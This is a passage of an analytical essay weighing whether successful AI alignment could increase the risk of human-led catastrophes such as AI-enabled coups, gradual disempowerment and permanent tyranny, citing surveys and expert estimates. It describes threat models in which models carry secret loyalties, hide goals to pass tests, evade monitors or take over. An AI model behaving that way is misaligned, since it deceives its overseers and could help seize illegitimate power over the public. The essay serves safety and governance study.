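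Exclusive access means that a few executives or officials have much stronger AI than everybody else. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or secrecy. Automating AI research would also leave fewer people in a position to notice wrongdoing. Pistillo and colleagues note that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at once. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned AI, but reduced human oversight would also help an executive who wanted to build a hidden loyalty into a model.

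Better alignment increases some of these dangers more than others. A loyal workforce is useful to a plotter only if it stays loyal, and a hidden loyalty has to survive from one generation of AI to the next. Exclusive access is dangerous mostly because of the AI's capabilities, although its owner still needs it to cooperate.

### Three routes to power

The most direct route is a military coup using AI forces that are openly loyal to the plotter, secretly loyal to him, or hacked by him. He would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. He could even do without robots by hacking an AI adviser that most officers use and having it tell them all at once that the coup has already won. This is the bluff that Singh describes, coming from a source the officers trust.

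A private company could also build its own armed force. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company automates its research and then its other work, earns a fortune, and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots make tiny drones to attack military and political leaders. Today, raising a private army is slow and visible, and involves many people who might reveal the plan.

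An elected leader could move more gradually. AI could help him win elections, watch opponents, find legal loopholes and prosecute selectively under laws the state lacked the staff to enforce. He could then replace officials in bodies meant to check him, such as electoral commissions, with loyal AI. Eventually he might dissolve parliament without serious opposition.

| Route | Step | Does it need controllable AI? |
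|---|---|---|
| Military coup | The army replaces soldiers with AI | Not necessarily, if rivalry makes it accept the risk |
| | One person's orders come first | No, if people write the rules that way; yes, if the loyalty is hidden |
| | AI forces or an AI adviser help take the capital | Yes |
| Private force | The company gets rich and builds factories | Only as much as its customers require |
| | AI designs and makes weapons in secret | Yes |
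| | The weapons attack on command | Yes |
| Elected leader | The leader wins elections and harasses opponents | No, though AI makes this cheaper |
| | AI replaces officials who might refuse | Yes, but the leader can correct mistakes |
| | The leader dissolves parliament | Only if AI has replaced the soldiers and police he needs |

Unreliable AI would be a serious obstacle to building a secret private army, because thousands of tasks have to go right without outside help. It would hinder an elected leader much less. If an AI drafts a bad law or picks a weak case to prosecute, the leader can try again the next month, so better alignment would add least to this route to power. Political scientists already worry about this route most. Coups have become less common in recent decades, while concern about elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power has grown.

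Scenarios like these can show that a route is feasible and which steps a safeguard might block, but not how often anyone would succeed. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. If a coup needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, it succeeds about 3% of the time. Other routes would add to the total, but nobody can list them all. Past coups don't provide a rate either. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, and no plotter had AI of this kind. When Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high", they are judging how plausible the steps look.

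### Would other people's AI prevent it?

Courts, opposition parties, rival companies and foreign governments will have AI too, and could use it to expose a plot or defend their systems. This is a good objection as long as several companies have similarly capable models, as they did in late 2026. A company would struggle to build an army in secret if its competitors could look for signs of it and make equally good weapons.

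Davidson and colleagues reply that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up AI research. High costs might leave only one or two developers, or a government might merge competing developers into a single project. A merger could slow the race and improve security, but it would remove the competitors who could inspect the project's models for hidden loyalties.

Rivals' AI offers less protection against a head of state who already commands the army. A coup can be over in hours, and people who know about it can stop it only if they have enough force to resist or enough influence over the people and machines carrying it out.

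### Who decides which orders are illegitimate?

An AI trained to resist misuse might refuse to join a coup, but its developers would first have to define what counts as a coup. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a national emergency, and President Yoon Suk Yeol claimed there was such an emergency when he declared it in December 2024. The Constitutional Court ruled against him 111 days after receiving the case, but an AI soldier outside parliament on the night of the declaration would have had only minutes to decide whether to obey.

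A narrow rule, such as never stopping lawmakers from voting, might have been enough. The constitution let parliament demand an end to martial law whatever the state of the emergency, so an AI following that rule could have disobeyed without judging the declaration itself. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest another narrow rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. But such rules could fail in unusual cases, for example if armed rebels had occupied the parliament. If every copy of an AI misread such a case in the same way, the government could lose the use of all of them at once.

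Each way of settling cases where an AI's rules are unclear gives somebody power. If the AI tries to follow what the rule-writers intended, they can steer it through intentions that nobody else knows about. If it defers to a committee, the committee can use it to stage a coup. If it interprets the text for itself, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues recommend searching for as many difficult cases as possible and testing both the rules and the models against them.

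Someone must also verify that the AI will follow the rules outside of tests. A model secretly loyal to one person could refuse to assist every coup it is tested on and still help that person carry out a real one. The company that trained the model might be the only organisation with the skill to detect this loyalty, and the model might be loyal to that company's chief executive.

### When a ruler cannot trust the AI

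A ruler who doubted his AI's loyalty would face a problem like that of dictators, who have long feared their own soldiers. Many have protected themselves by creating rival forces or promoting relatives, but this can backfire. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, shows that security forces were more likely to defect during protests where rulers had used a broad set of such measures, though rulers may have used them because they already had reason to worry.

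A cautious ruler could have AI from several suppliers watch each other, or keep people in charge of the most important weapons. Those people could refuse his orders, so he would still have some of the dependence on others that he wanted to escape. Distrust of AI therefore preserves a check on power even when it does not prevent a coup.

However, this check only works if the ruler sees a reason to distrust the AI. Davidson and colleagues expect people to avoid staging a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. But a plotter might use an AI that hid its own goals, and the coup could succeed, leaving him in power until the AI took it from him.

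Half-successful alignment could therefore raise both risks. Suppose 50 of 100 AI systems are misaligned and fail tests for it, while ten of the other 50 pass but are hiding goals of their own. A plotter who avoids the systems that failed can choose from 40 that would serve him and ten that would betray him. Now suppose better training fixes half of the systems that failed and teaches the other half to hide their faults. All 100 now pass, and 65 would serve him while 35 would betray him. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether a method removes bad goals or only the signs of them. Methods that reliably exposed hidden goals would help with both risks, since a plotter might have planted the goals or they might have arisen by accident in training.

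### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. The main ones address different dangers:

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that make AI follow the law and refuse to plant hidden loyalties | Leaders ordering AI to help with a coup | Whoever controls the training can remove the refusals |
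| Audits of models, their training data and code | Hidden loyalties | Auditors may have weaker AI or too little access |
| Several suppliers of military AI | One developer controlling the armed forces | All the systems may still obey the same president |
| Shared access to the strongest AI | A small group gaining a large secret advantage | Criminals and hostile states may get access too |

Developers could limit the last weakness by sharing dangerous abilities with auditors, lawmakers from several parties and other trusted groups instead of the public. Davidson and colleagues also recommend security that constrains even the most senior executives. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but they think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That is plausible, so an imperfect safeguard could prevent many attempts.

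Later work makes the proposals for countering hidden loyalties more specific. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the AI being evaluated, because an attacker with access to training could compromise the tools as well. Banerjee and Aarne find that all the main defences, from securing developers' computers to monitoring models in use, remain underdeveloped, and they doubt that the market alone will pay for them. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body to set a standard for reporting how much research, review and decision-making companies have handed to AI.

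Some safeguards had begun to appear by 2026. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by considering whether the people seeking it use a fair process, remain accountable and act openly. But the constitution covers only general-use Claude models, so a specialised model could follow different rules. Six large companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors, who could help find hidden loyalties if they can examine the training data and the inside of the models.

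Governments and companies have also taken partial steps towards using several AI suppliers and sharing access. The Pentagon made agreements with four AI companies in July 2025, though it later excluded Anthropic. Project Glasswing gave organizations outside Anthropic access to AI with unusual hacking ability, but Anthropic chose which ones.

Terms of service are another proposed safeguard against officials misusing AI. Davidson and colleagues saw them as promising because a government cannot change a contract on its own. But since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the US government has weakened this safeguard by moving to reject contracts that limit its lawful use of AI.

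### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

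Power could become concentrated even if every AI obeyed its owner. Suppose one company replaces most of its staff with AI and its rivals follow to stay in business. The government then collects less tax from wages, so it comes to depend on a few AI companies for its income and listens to them more closely. Voters might object, but by then AI could also be producing much of the news they read and the advice their politicians receive. A country that tried to reverse the process alone would risk falling behind others. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes in the economy, culture and government could reinforce one another until people permanently lost control over their future.

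Davidson and colleagues describe a related danger, similar to the resource curse. Governments that depend on oil revenue often become less accountable, and revenue from AI could have the same effect. Gradual disempowerment could therefore make a coup easier.

Pensioners in rich democracies have a great deal of influence without having jobs, because they vote and the law protects their property. But people still staff the courts, armies and election offices that uphold those rights, and younger workers pay much of the cost of pensions. Nobody knows whether those rights would last if AI did nearly all the work. If people had AI systems that served them as well as companies' systems served companies, AI might help them defend their interests, for example by explaining a complicated law or organising a campaign.

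Reliable AI would speed up this process by making it safer to replace people. The safeguards against coups would do little to stop it, since auditors would find no hidden loyalty and the AI would receive no illegitimate orders to refuse. Governments would have to decide who owns AI, how to tax it and which decisions to reserve for people, even when that is slower. AI companies already face this last choice. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person to respond.

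## Could humanity recover from a human-directed catastrophe?

Even if alignment made attacks and coups more likely, it could still be worthwhile if people could recover from those disasters but not from an AI takeover. To recover, survivors would need enough control over their own lives to put things right, and even then recovery would not help the people who had died. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years but murdered about a quarter of the population, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

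### Four kinds of disaster

The prospects for recovery depend on how many people survive, who holds power afterwards and whether anyone can still oppose them:

| | Survival | Who holds power | Can opposition continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty attack | Probably most people, almost certainly some | Surviving governments, or local groups if those collapse | Yes |
| War | Probably most people, almost certainly some | The winner, or several weakened states | Usually, unless one side wins everything |
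| Human takeover | Probably most people, if the ruler wants subjects | One person or a small group | At first, but perhaps not for long |
| AI takeover | Very uncertain | The AI | Only if the AI tolerates it or fails to stop it |

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the 14th century. The population took roughly two centuries to recover, but kingdoms, churches and universities survived. If an engineered pandemic killed 99% of the world's eight billion people, 80 million would survive, about the population of Germany. If their numbers then grew by 1% a year, the population would return to its old size in about 460 years. But the recipe for the pathogen might survive too. If there were a 1% chance each year of somebody using it again, the next attack would come after about 100 years on average, long before the population had recovered.

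Germany and Japan rebuilt within decades of losing the Second World War, with help from the victors. A victor with far better AI than anyone else might instead rule the losers permanently, in which case the war would end in a human takeover.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways of losing power. People are dominated when somebody illegitimately controls what they do, and incapacitated when they can no longer build a decent life. Humanity is disenfranchised when it collectively loses influence over the course of civilisation. A dictator could dominate and incapacitate billions of people without disenfranchising humanity, because a human would still be making the decisions. To everyone else, life under a dictator might at first seem hardly different from disenfranchisement, but the distinction matters for recovery because a human ruler may have a change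 of heart and will normally grow old and die.

### How dictatorships have ended

Most people who seize power or attack others need other people alive to get what they want. A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay, and a dictator needs subjects. There are exceptions. The leader of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, prophesied the end of the world.

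Dictatorships have also been fairly short-lived. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by its basic rules and the group its leaders come from, so one regime can outlive several leaders. On average, leaders lasted about seven years before being forced out, and regimes lasted about 14 years. If the risk of falling were constant, that average would mean a risk of about 7% a year, and fewer than one regime in 1,000 would last a century. Monarchies fell at a rate of only about 2% a year, at which 13% would last a century.

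When a dictatorship falls, another often replaces it. More than half of the breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to a new autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of all changes of leader led to democracy. But people usually got another chance at democracy. If each breakdown had a 45% chance of leading to democracy, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of three breakdowns did. At 14 years per regime, three breakdowns would take about four decades.

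A ruler's death may do little to help a society recover, because the regime usually survives it. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) describes research by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor on all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still in place a year later, compared with 43% when leaders left in other ways. According to the same researchers' article for Good Authority, coups took place in 6% of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32% for other departures. A researcher told Meduza (2023) that even when a ruler has concentrated power in himself for 20 years, the regime survives his death about 80% of the time, because the elite has good reason to keep things as they are.

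However, a regime can survive and still become much less brutal. The economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao (Econlib, 2005). Both regimes count as survivors in statistics like these. Caplan thinks revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", so the outlook is bleak until the founders die (Econlib). This evidence suggests that a ruler's death is more likely to bring milder rule than freedom, and even milder rule depends on successors who want something different.

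### What AI could change

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan asks whether totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of life, were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky that they were. He thinks their survival depends mainly on succession. A regime needs future leaders who still believe in it, so it has reason to shield them from foreign ideas. But a country that shuts itself off falls behind its rivals. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

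On Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000 at 5%. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remains. These are guesses, but they show how much his view depends on there being rival countries. Many still exist, and *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) reports that none earns more than a quarter of world GDP.

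Caplan also worries that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government. A survivable pandemic might therefore do lasting harm if governments responded by creating a single authority with the power to watch everyone, and a dictator later took control of it.

Clare's profile explains how AI could weaken each of the forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, but a state with much better AI might defeat or intimidate its rivals. Internal opponents have needed to meet and organise, which AI surveillance could make nearly impossible. An AI could also keep pursuing a ruler's aims after he died.

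Surveillance used to take many people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, yet the regime still fell after security forces let huge crowds march through Leipzig in 1989. AI could replace both the informers and the soldiers who might hesitate to stop a protest.

Making a dictatorship last longer is still much easier than making it permanent. If AI cut the 7% annual hazard to 0.7%, a regime would have about an even chance of lasting a century, but less than one chance in 1,000 of lasting a millennium. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years would require an annual hazard of about 0.07%, a hundredth of the historical average.

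Clare estimates a 0.3% chance of permanent totalitarianism over roughly the next century by multiplying a 25% chance that technology makes it possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Althaus reports that an earlier version of Clare's profile put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thought there was a considerably higher chance of such a regime controlling a substantial part of humanity's future. Clare's estimate rose about a hundredfold between versions, which shows how little evidence there is to constrain it.

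### How a goal could outlast its owner

Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very hard to ever change. The most detailed study of how AI could produce it is *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that institutions run by AGI could preserve a set of goals and competently pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The argument begins with digital storage. A ruler's instructions, or the parameters of an AI trained to follow them, are a string of ones and zeros that a computer can copy exactly. If the string has a billion digits, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year, a single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors a year.

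Now suppose the machines keep three copies, compare them once a year and correct any digit that differs from the other two. An error would survive only if the same digit flipped in two copies in the same year, which would happen about once in 330 years. With five copies, the same digit would have to flip in at least three, about once in 100 million years. These figures are invented, and they assume that faults in different copies are independent, so the copies would have to be far enough apart that one fire or bomb could not destroy them all. Real error-correcting codes achieve the same effect with less storage.

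A political party can preserve its founder's writings word for word, but each generation interprets them differently, and human institutions have no way to restore the original interpretation. An AI's interpretation could also drift as it learned, but its operators could restore the AI from the original copy, or ask a fresh copy whether the founder would have approved of a new policy.

Even perfect storage of an AI would not let a human ruler lock in his aims unless the original AI shared them, so this kind of lock-in depends on alignment succeeding. Alignment would also have to meet a higher standard than in a coup, which might need AI that obeys for only a few days. For lock-in, the AI must stay loyal for centuries, in situations nobody foresaw and with no ruler left to correct it. It would need what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call static alignment, since its goals must not follow the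 changing wishes of the people it governs.

Replacing old AI with better AI would create further risks. If each new generation had a 1% chance of failing to inherit the ruler's goals, those goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 replacements. A ruler could avoid this by never upgrading, but then a rival with newer AI might overthrow the regime. This is Caplan's dilemma with new AI models in place of young party officials. A ruler with no rivals wouldn't face it, and Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution strong enough to defeat any challenger.

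In *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his own case for the importance of this century because he had no in-depth technical report on it. Finnveden and colleagues later partly filled that gap. They make a good case that lock-in is technically feasible, but they cannot show how likely anyone is to gain and keep the necessary dominance.

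An AI that had seized power for itself could protect its goals in the same way. It would not have to deal with a founder's death, so an AI takeover still looks harder to reverse than a human one. But the difference shrinks as a human ruler's AI becomes more reliable.

### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human ruler might be worse than an AI one. Evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely. Davidson considers current models kinder and more honest than most people. He also thinks a human is more likely than an AI to be cruel out of sadism or revenge, and to make disastrous mistakes.

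But we have to compare the people and AI systems that would actually seize power. Suppose we score the values of people and AI systems in general, with higher scores being better. People average 0, and about two-thirds of them score between −1 and 1. AI systems average 1, but their values are much less certain, so about two-thirds score between −2 and 4. If the scores follow bell curves and only those below −2 seize power, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. In this invented example, the AI systems that seize power have worse values than the people who do, even though AI systems have better values on average.

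Davidson thinks this view is too hard on AI. An AI might seize power because training had failed to make it respect rules and accept correction, even if its other aims were fairly good. If seizing power were unrelated to the scores, AI rulers would average 1 and human rulers 0. He expects stronger selection among people, because those willing to take over the world are likely to be self-obsessed and callous. Caplan's view of revolutionaries supports this.

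Davidson's premise about AI is less secure. He admits that future models may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness, and that such models might use the future for something people would find worthless. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, added that a capable AI has reason to behave well in training whatever its goals. Davidson wrote before OpenAI cancelled a model for deceiving people and exceeding its instructions. The model's behaviour was not cruel, but it makes an AI's friendly manner weaker evidence of good values.

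Another objection was that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many goals an AI might have would lead to extinction. One reply was that nobody knows what a person with absolute power would do. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and a Hitler who could replace everyone with machines might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The objector answered that the survivors would still have some chance of a better future, while extinction would leave none. This seems right for anyone who cares mainly about recovery, but another commenter thought some people would inflict suffering so severe that extinction would be preferable.

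A human ruler might also improve. Davidson suggests that many people do harm to get ahead, and that someone who already ruled a world of plenty would have less reason to. Such a ruler could give everyone a comfortable life, or even share power, while giving up little himself. But Caplan argues that only a small fraction of totalitarian brutality was necessary to retain power, and that most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants. Security might therefore make an opportunist less brutal, but not an ideologue. A ruler who locked in his aims early also could not act on a later change of heart.

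Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but the comparison also depends on how hard alignment is. One commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy, because an AI that took over would probably still have absorbed many human values. If alignment is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything, and a human ruler looks better. The case for Davidson's view is therefore weakest when alignment is hard, which is also when AI takeover is most likely.

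### How much weight to give a recoverable disaster

In the example with a 20% chance of misaligned catastrophe and a 10% chance of human-directed catastrophe, alignment did net harm only if it raised the human-directed risk above 28%. That assumed all catastrophes were equally bad. Now suppose that, before alignment, people would recover from nine in ten human-directed catastrophes, while the tenth would be a permanent tyranny. The table shows how far the human-directed risk would have to rise for alignment to bring no net gain, if an AI takeover has a weight of 1:

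| Weight of a recoverable disaster | One in ten still permanent after alignment; tyranny has a weight of 1 | Half permanent after alignment; tyranny has a weight of 1 | Half permanent after alignment; tyranny has a weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 100% | 39% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 19% |

Someone who gives recoverable disasters little weight, and expects most human-directed catastrophes to remain recoverable, should favour alignment even if such a catastrophe became certain. But reliable AI could also make a tyranny permanent, so alignment might increase the share of human-directed catastrophes that are permanent. If half of them became permanent, and a permanent tyranny were twice as bad as an AI takeover, the weight given to recoverable disasters would hardly matter.

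The AI takeovers that alignment research prevents may also be milder than average. A commenter on Davidson's essay suggested that the relevant comparison is between worlds that barely solve alignment and worlds that barely fail, and that an AI in the latter is more likely to keep some human values. If the prevented takeovers were half as bad as assumed in the table, the 44% in the first column would fall to 26%.

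## Expert estimates of the risk left after alignment

To judge whether alignment is worthwhile, we need to know how likely an AI takeover is and how likely another AI catastrophe would be without one. Most experts give a single figure covering both. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views and set off a public argument about the odds of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives those odds as 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* report similar estimates from a senior Anthropic researcher and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

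We cannot tell from an overall risk estimate how much of the risk alignment would remove. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, for example, includes "intentional misuse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

### Two early attempts to separate the causes

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide 100% among the possible causes. They sent the survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 (56%) replied.

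Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control of the future. The other two were war and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. When Carlier and colleagues added up each person's answers for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50%.

Respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. They were also unsure of their answers, reporting a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

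These answers are shares of the total risk, so they don't measure how large it is. Suppose two people both attribute half of the risk to misalignment. If one puts the total at 20%, that implies a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment and a 10% chance of another kind. If the misalignment catastrophe doesn't happen, the remaining risk is 10/90, or 11%. If the other person puts the total at 50%, the remaining risk is 25/75, or 33%.

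Alignment might also remove some of the remaining risk. Carlier and colleagues meant to include catastrophes that better use of AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war that an aligned AGI could have stopped, though they admitted their instructions did not make this clear.

In 2023 Paul Christiano gave separate estimates for takeover and other disasters, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out:

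| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future | 46% |

The total covers the ten years after somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano did not limit the takeover figure to that period, but he said that almost all of the takeover risk fell within it, so we can reasonably subtract the takeover figure from the total. That leaves a 24% chance of a bad outcome without a takeover. There is a 78% chance of no takeover, so the chance of a bad outcome given no takeover is 24/78, or about 31%.

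On these figures, alignment that prevented every takeover and changed nothing else would reduce the total risk from 46% to 31%. For alignment to do net harm, the other risks would have to grow by about half, to more than 46%. In the earlier example, the human-directed risk had to nearly triple.

The 31% covers more than misuse. Besides war, terrorism and dystopia, it includes people driving themselves crazy or making unwise commitments during a period of very rapid change, which could happen without anyone intending harm.

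The number is also very rough. Christiano told readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. If his takeover estimate stayed at 22% while the total varied over that range, the risk if no takeover happened would vary from 14% to 56%. He said that only one of his estimates was related to his job, the 15% chance of takeover by AI systems that people themselves build. He did not recommend deferring even to that one.

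One commenter put takeover at 24%, almost the same as Christiano, but doom of every kind at only 31%. That leaves 7/76, or about 9%, for other disasters if there is no takeover. The commenter thought that the world was robust and that derailing it would take active effort. (The commenter also left 33% for outcomes too uncertain to call good or bad. If all of those turned out badly, the remaining risk would be 53%.)

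Christiano's estimates are more than three years old. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 under two scenarios: business as usual, and one in which governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

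| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The experts therefore considered people at least as dangerous as misaligned AI over this period. But the ranking is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation alone runs from 12% to 25%. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so a different set of experts rated each risk.

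A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One very expensive cyberattack could qualify, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of permanent disasters. The power centralisation category also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much milder than a coup.

The experts expected the same efforts to reduce all three risks. This is slightly reassuring because it suggests they saw no unavoidable trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. However, Saeri and colleagues did not specify what the efforts were, so some experts may have imagined better laws and security instead of better alignment.

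The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that used a much higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The estimate for 2030 was 1% even with rapid progress. Experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Rapid progress could increase both misalignment and misuse, so these estimates do not separate the two.

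The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (February 2026) had 59 respondents who were due to attend a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers did not ask them to break this estimate down by cause, and some respondents did not consider every form of disempowerment bad.

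When the organisers asked where the field should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on people using AI to take over. The group leaned slightly towards less work on misaligned AI. These answers don't show that respondents thought human takeover was more likely, since someone could consider misalignment the larger danger and still think the next researcher would do more good on a neglected problem.

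The sample was also narrow. One critic said the organisers had chosen people with similar views and promoted essays about human takeover beforehand. An organiser accepted that this had some effect, but thought many people had answered before reading the essays.

### Why these estimates do not test the argument

Christiano's 31% estimate is conditional on no takeover, while the argument about alignment is a causal claim about what would change if alignment succeeded. The two can differ because futures in which alignment succeeds may also be better governed.

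Suppose half of all possible futures have careful governments and half have careless ones. Alignment succeeds in 90% of the careful futures and 50% of the careless ones. Where it succeeds, people go on to cause a catastrophe in 5% of the careful futures and 30% of the careless ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

Among futures where alignment succeeds, nearly two-thirds have careful governments, and the chance of a human-directed catastrophe is about 14%. If a breakthrough made alignment succeed in every future, only half would have careful governments, and the chance would be 17.5%. The 14% estimate is too low for the risk after a breakthrough because it leaves out many of the futures with careless governments that the breakthrough would affect.

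The conditional estimate could also overstate the misuse that would follow a difficult breakthrough that only a few laboratories could use. Alignment might succeed mostly in futures where it is easy, so the estimate would mainly reflect misuse in futures where almost anyone could build controllable AI.

To tell whether alignment had made people more dangerous, we would need to compare the 17.5% with how often people would have caused a catastrophe in the same futures without the breakthrough. If that figure were 8%, alignment would have more than doubled the danger from people, but if it were also 17.5%, alignment would have added nothing to it.

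In a discussion of AI-enabled coups, one participant argued that a successful coup would be a reason to expect less risk of AI takeover afterwards, partly because the AI had evidently handed power back to the person giving the orders. The coup would be evidence that alignment was working, but staging it would not make the AI any better aligned.

### What a survey would have to ask

A survey could test the argument by asking each expert to compare two futures that are identical until, say, 2028, when researchers discover a cheap and dependable method of alignment in one but not the other. For each future, the expert would estimate the total chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the chance of a human-directed one.

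The survey should let the two futures diverge after 2028. If experts had to assume the same laws, pace of deployment and number of AI developers in both, their estimates would exclude the racing and loss of caution that, according to the argument, successful alignment would cause.

A higher estimate of total risk for the future with the method would support the strong claim that alignment does net harm. A higher estimate of human-directed risk would support the middle claim only if it also appeared in futures where AI would not have taken over with or without the method, so the survey would need to ask about those futures separately.

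None of the surveys described here asked these questions. Bensinger (2021) came closest in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and separately how likely this was because AI had not done what the people deploying it intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. The first question is causal, but it covers only futures that more research would have improved, so respondents could not report futures that successful research would make worse.

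In reply to a reader, Christiano also estimated that the chance of takeover by AI systems that people build would be about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with his actual estimate of 15%. By those figures, efforts to avoid takeover would do net harm only if they added more than about 35 percentage points of other catastrophic risk. But he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, and his reply did not cover how the same efforts would affect misuse.

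Answers to such a survey would depend heavily on its wording. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which had 2,778 respondents, one group gave a median 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median 10% chance that humanity's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, although this possibility is part of the first and cannot be more likely. Asking the same people about both futures would at least make such contradictions easier to notice.

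### Who fears people, and who fears misaligned AI

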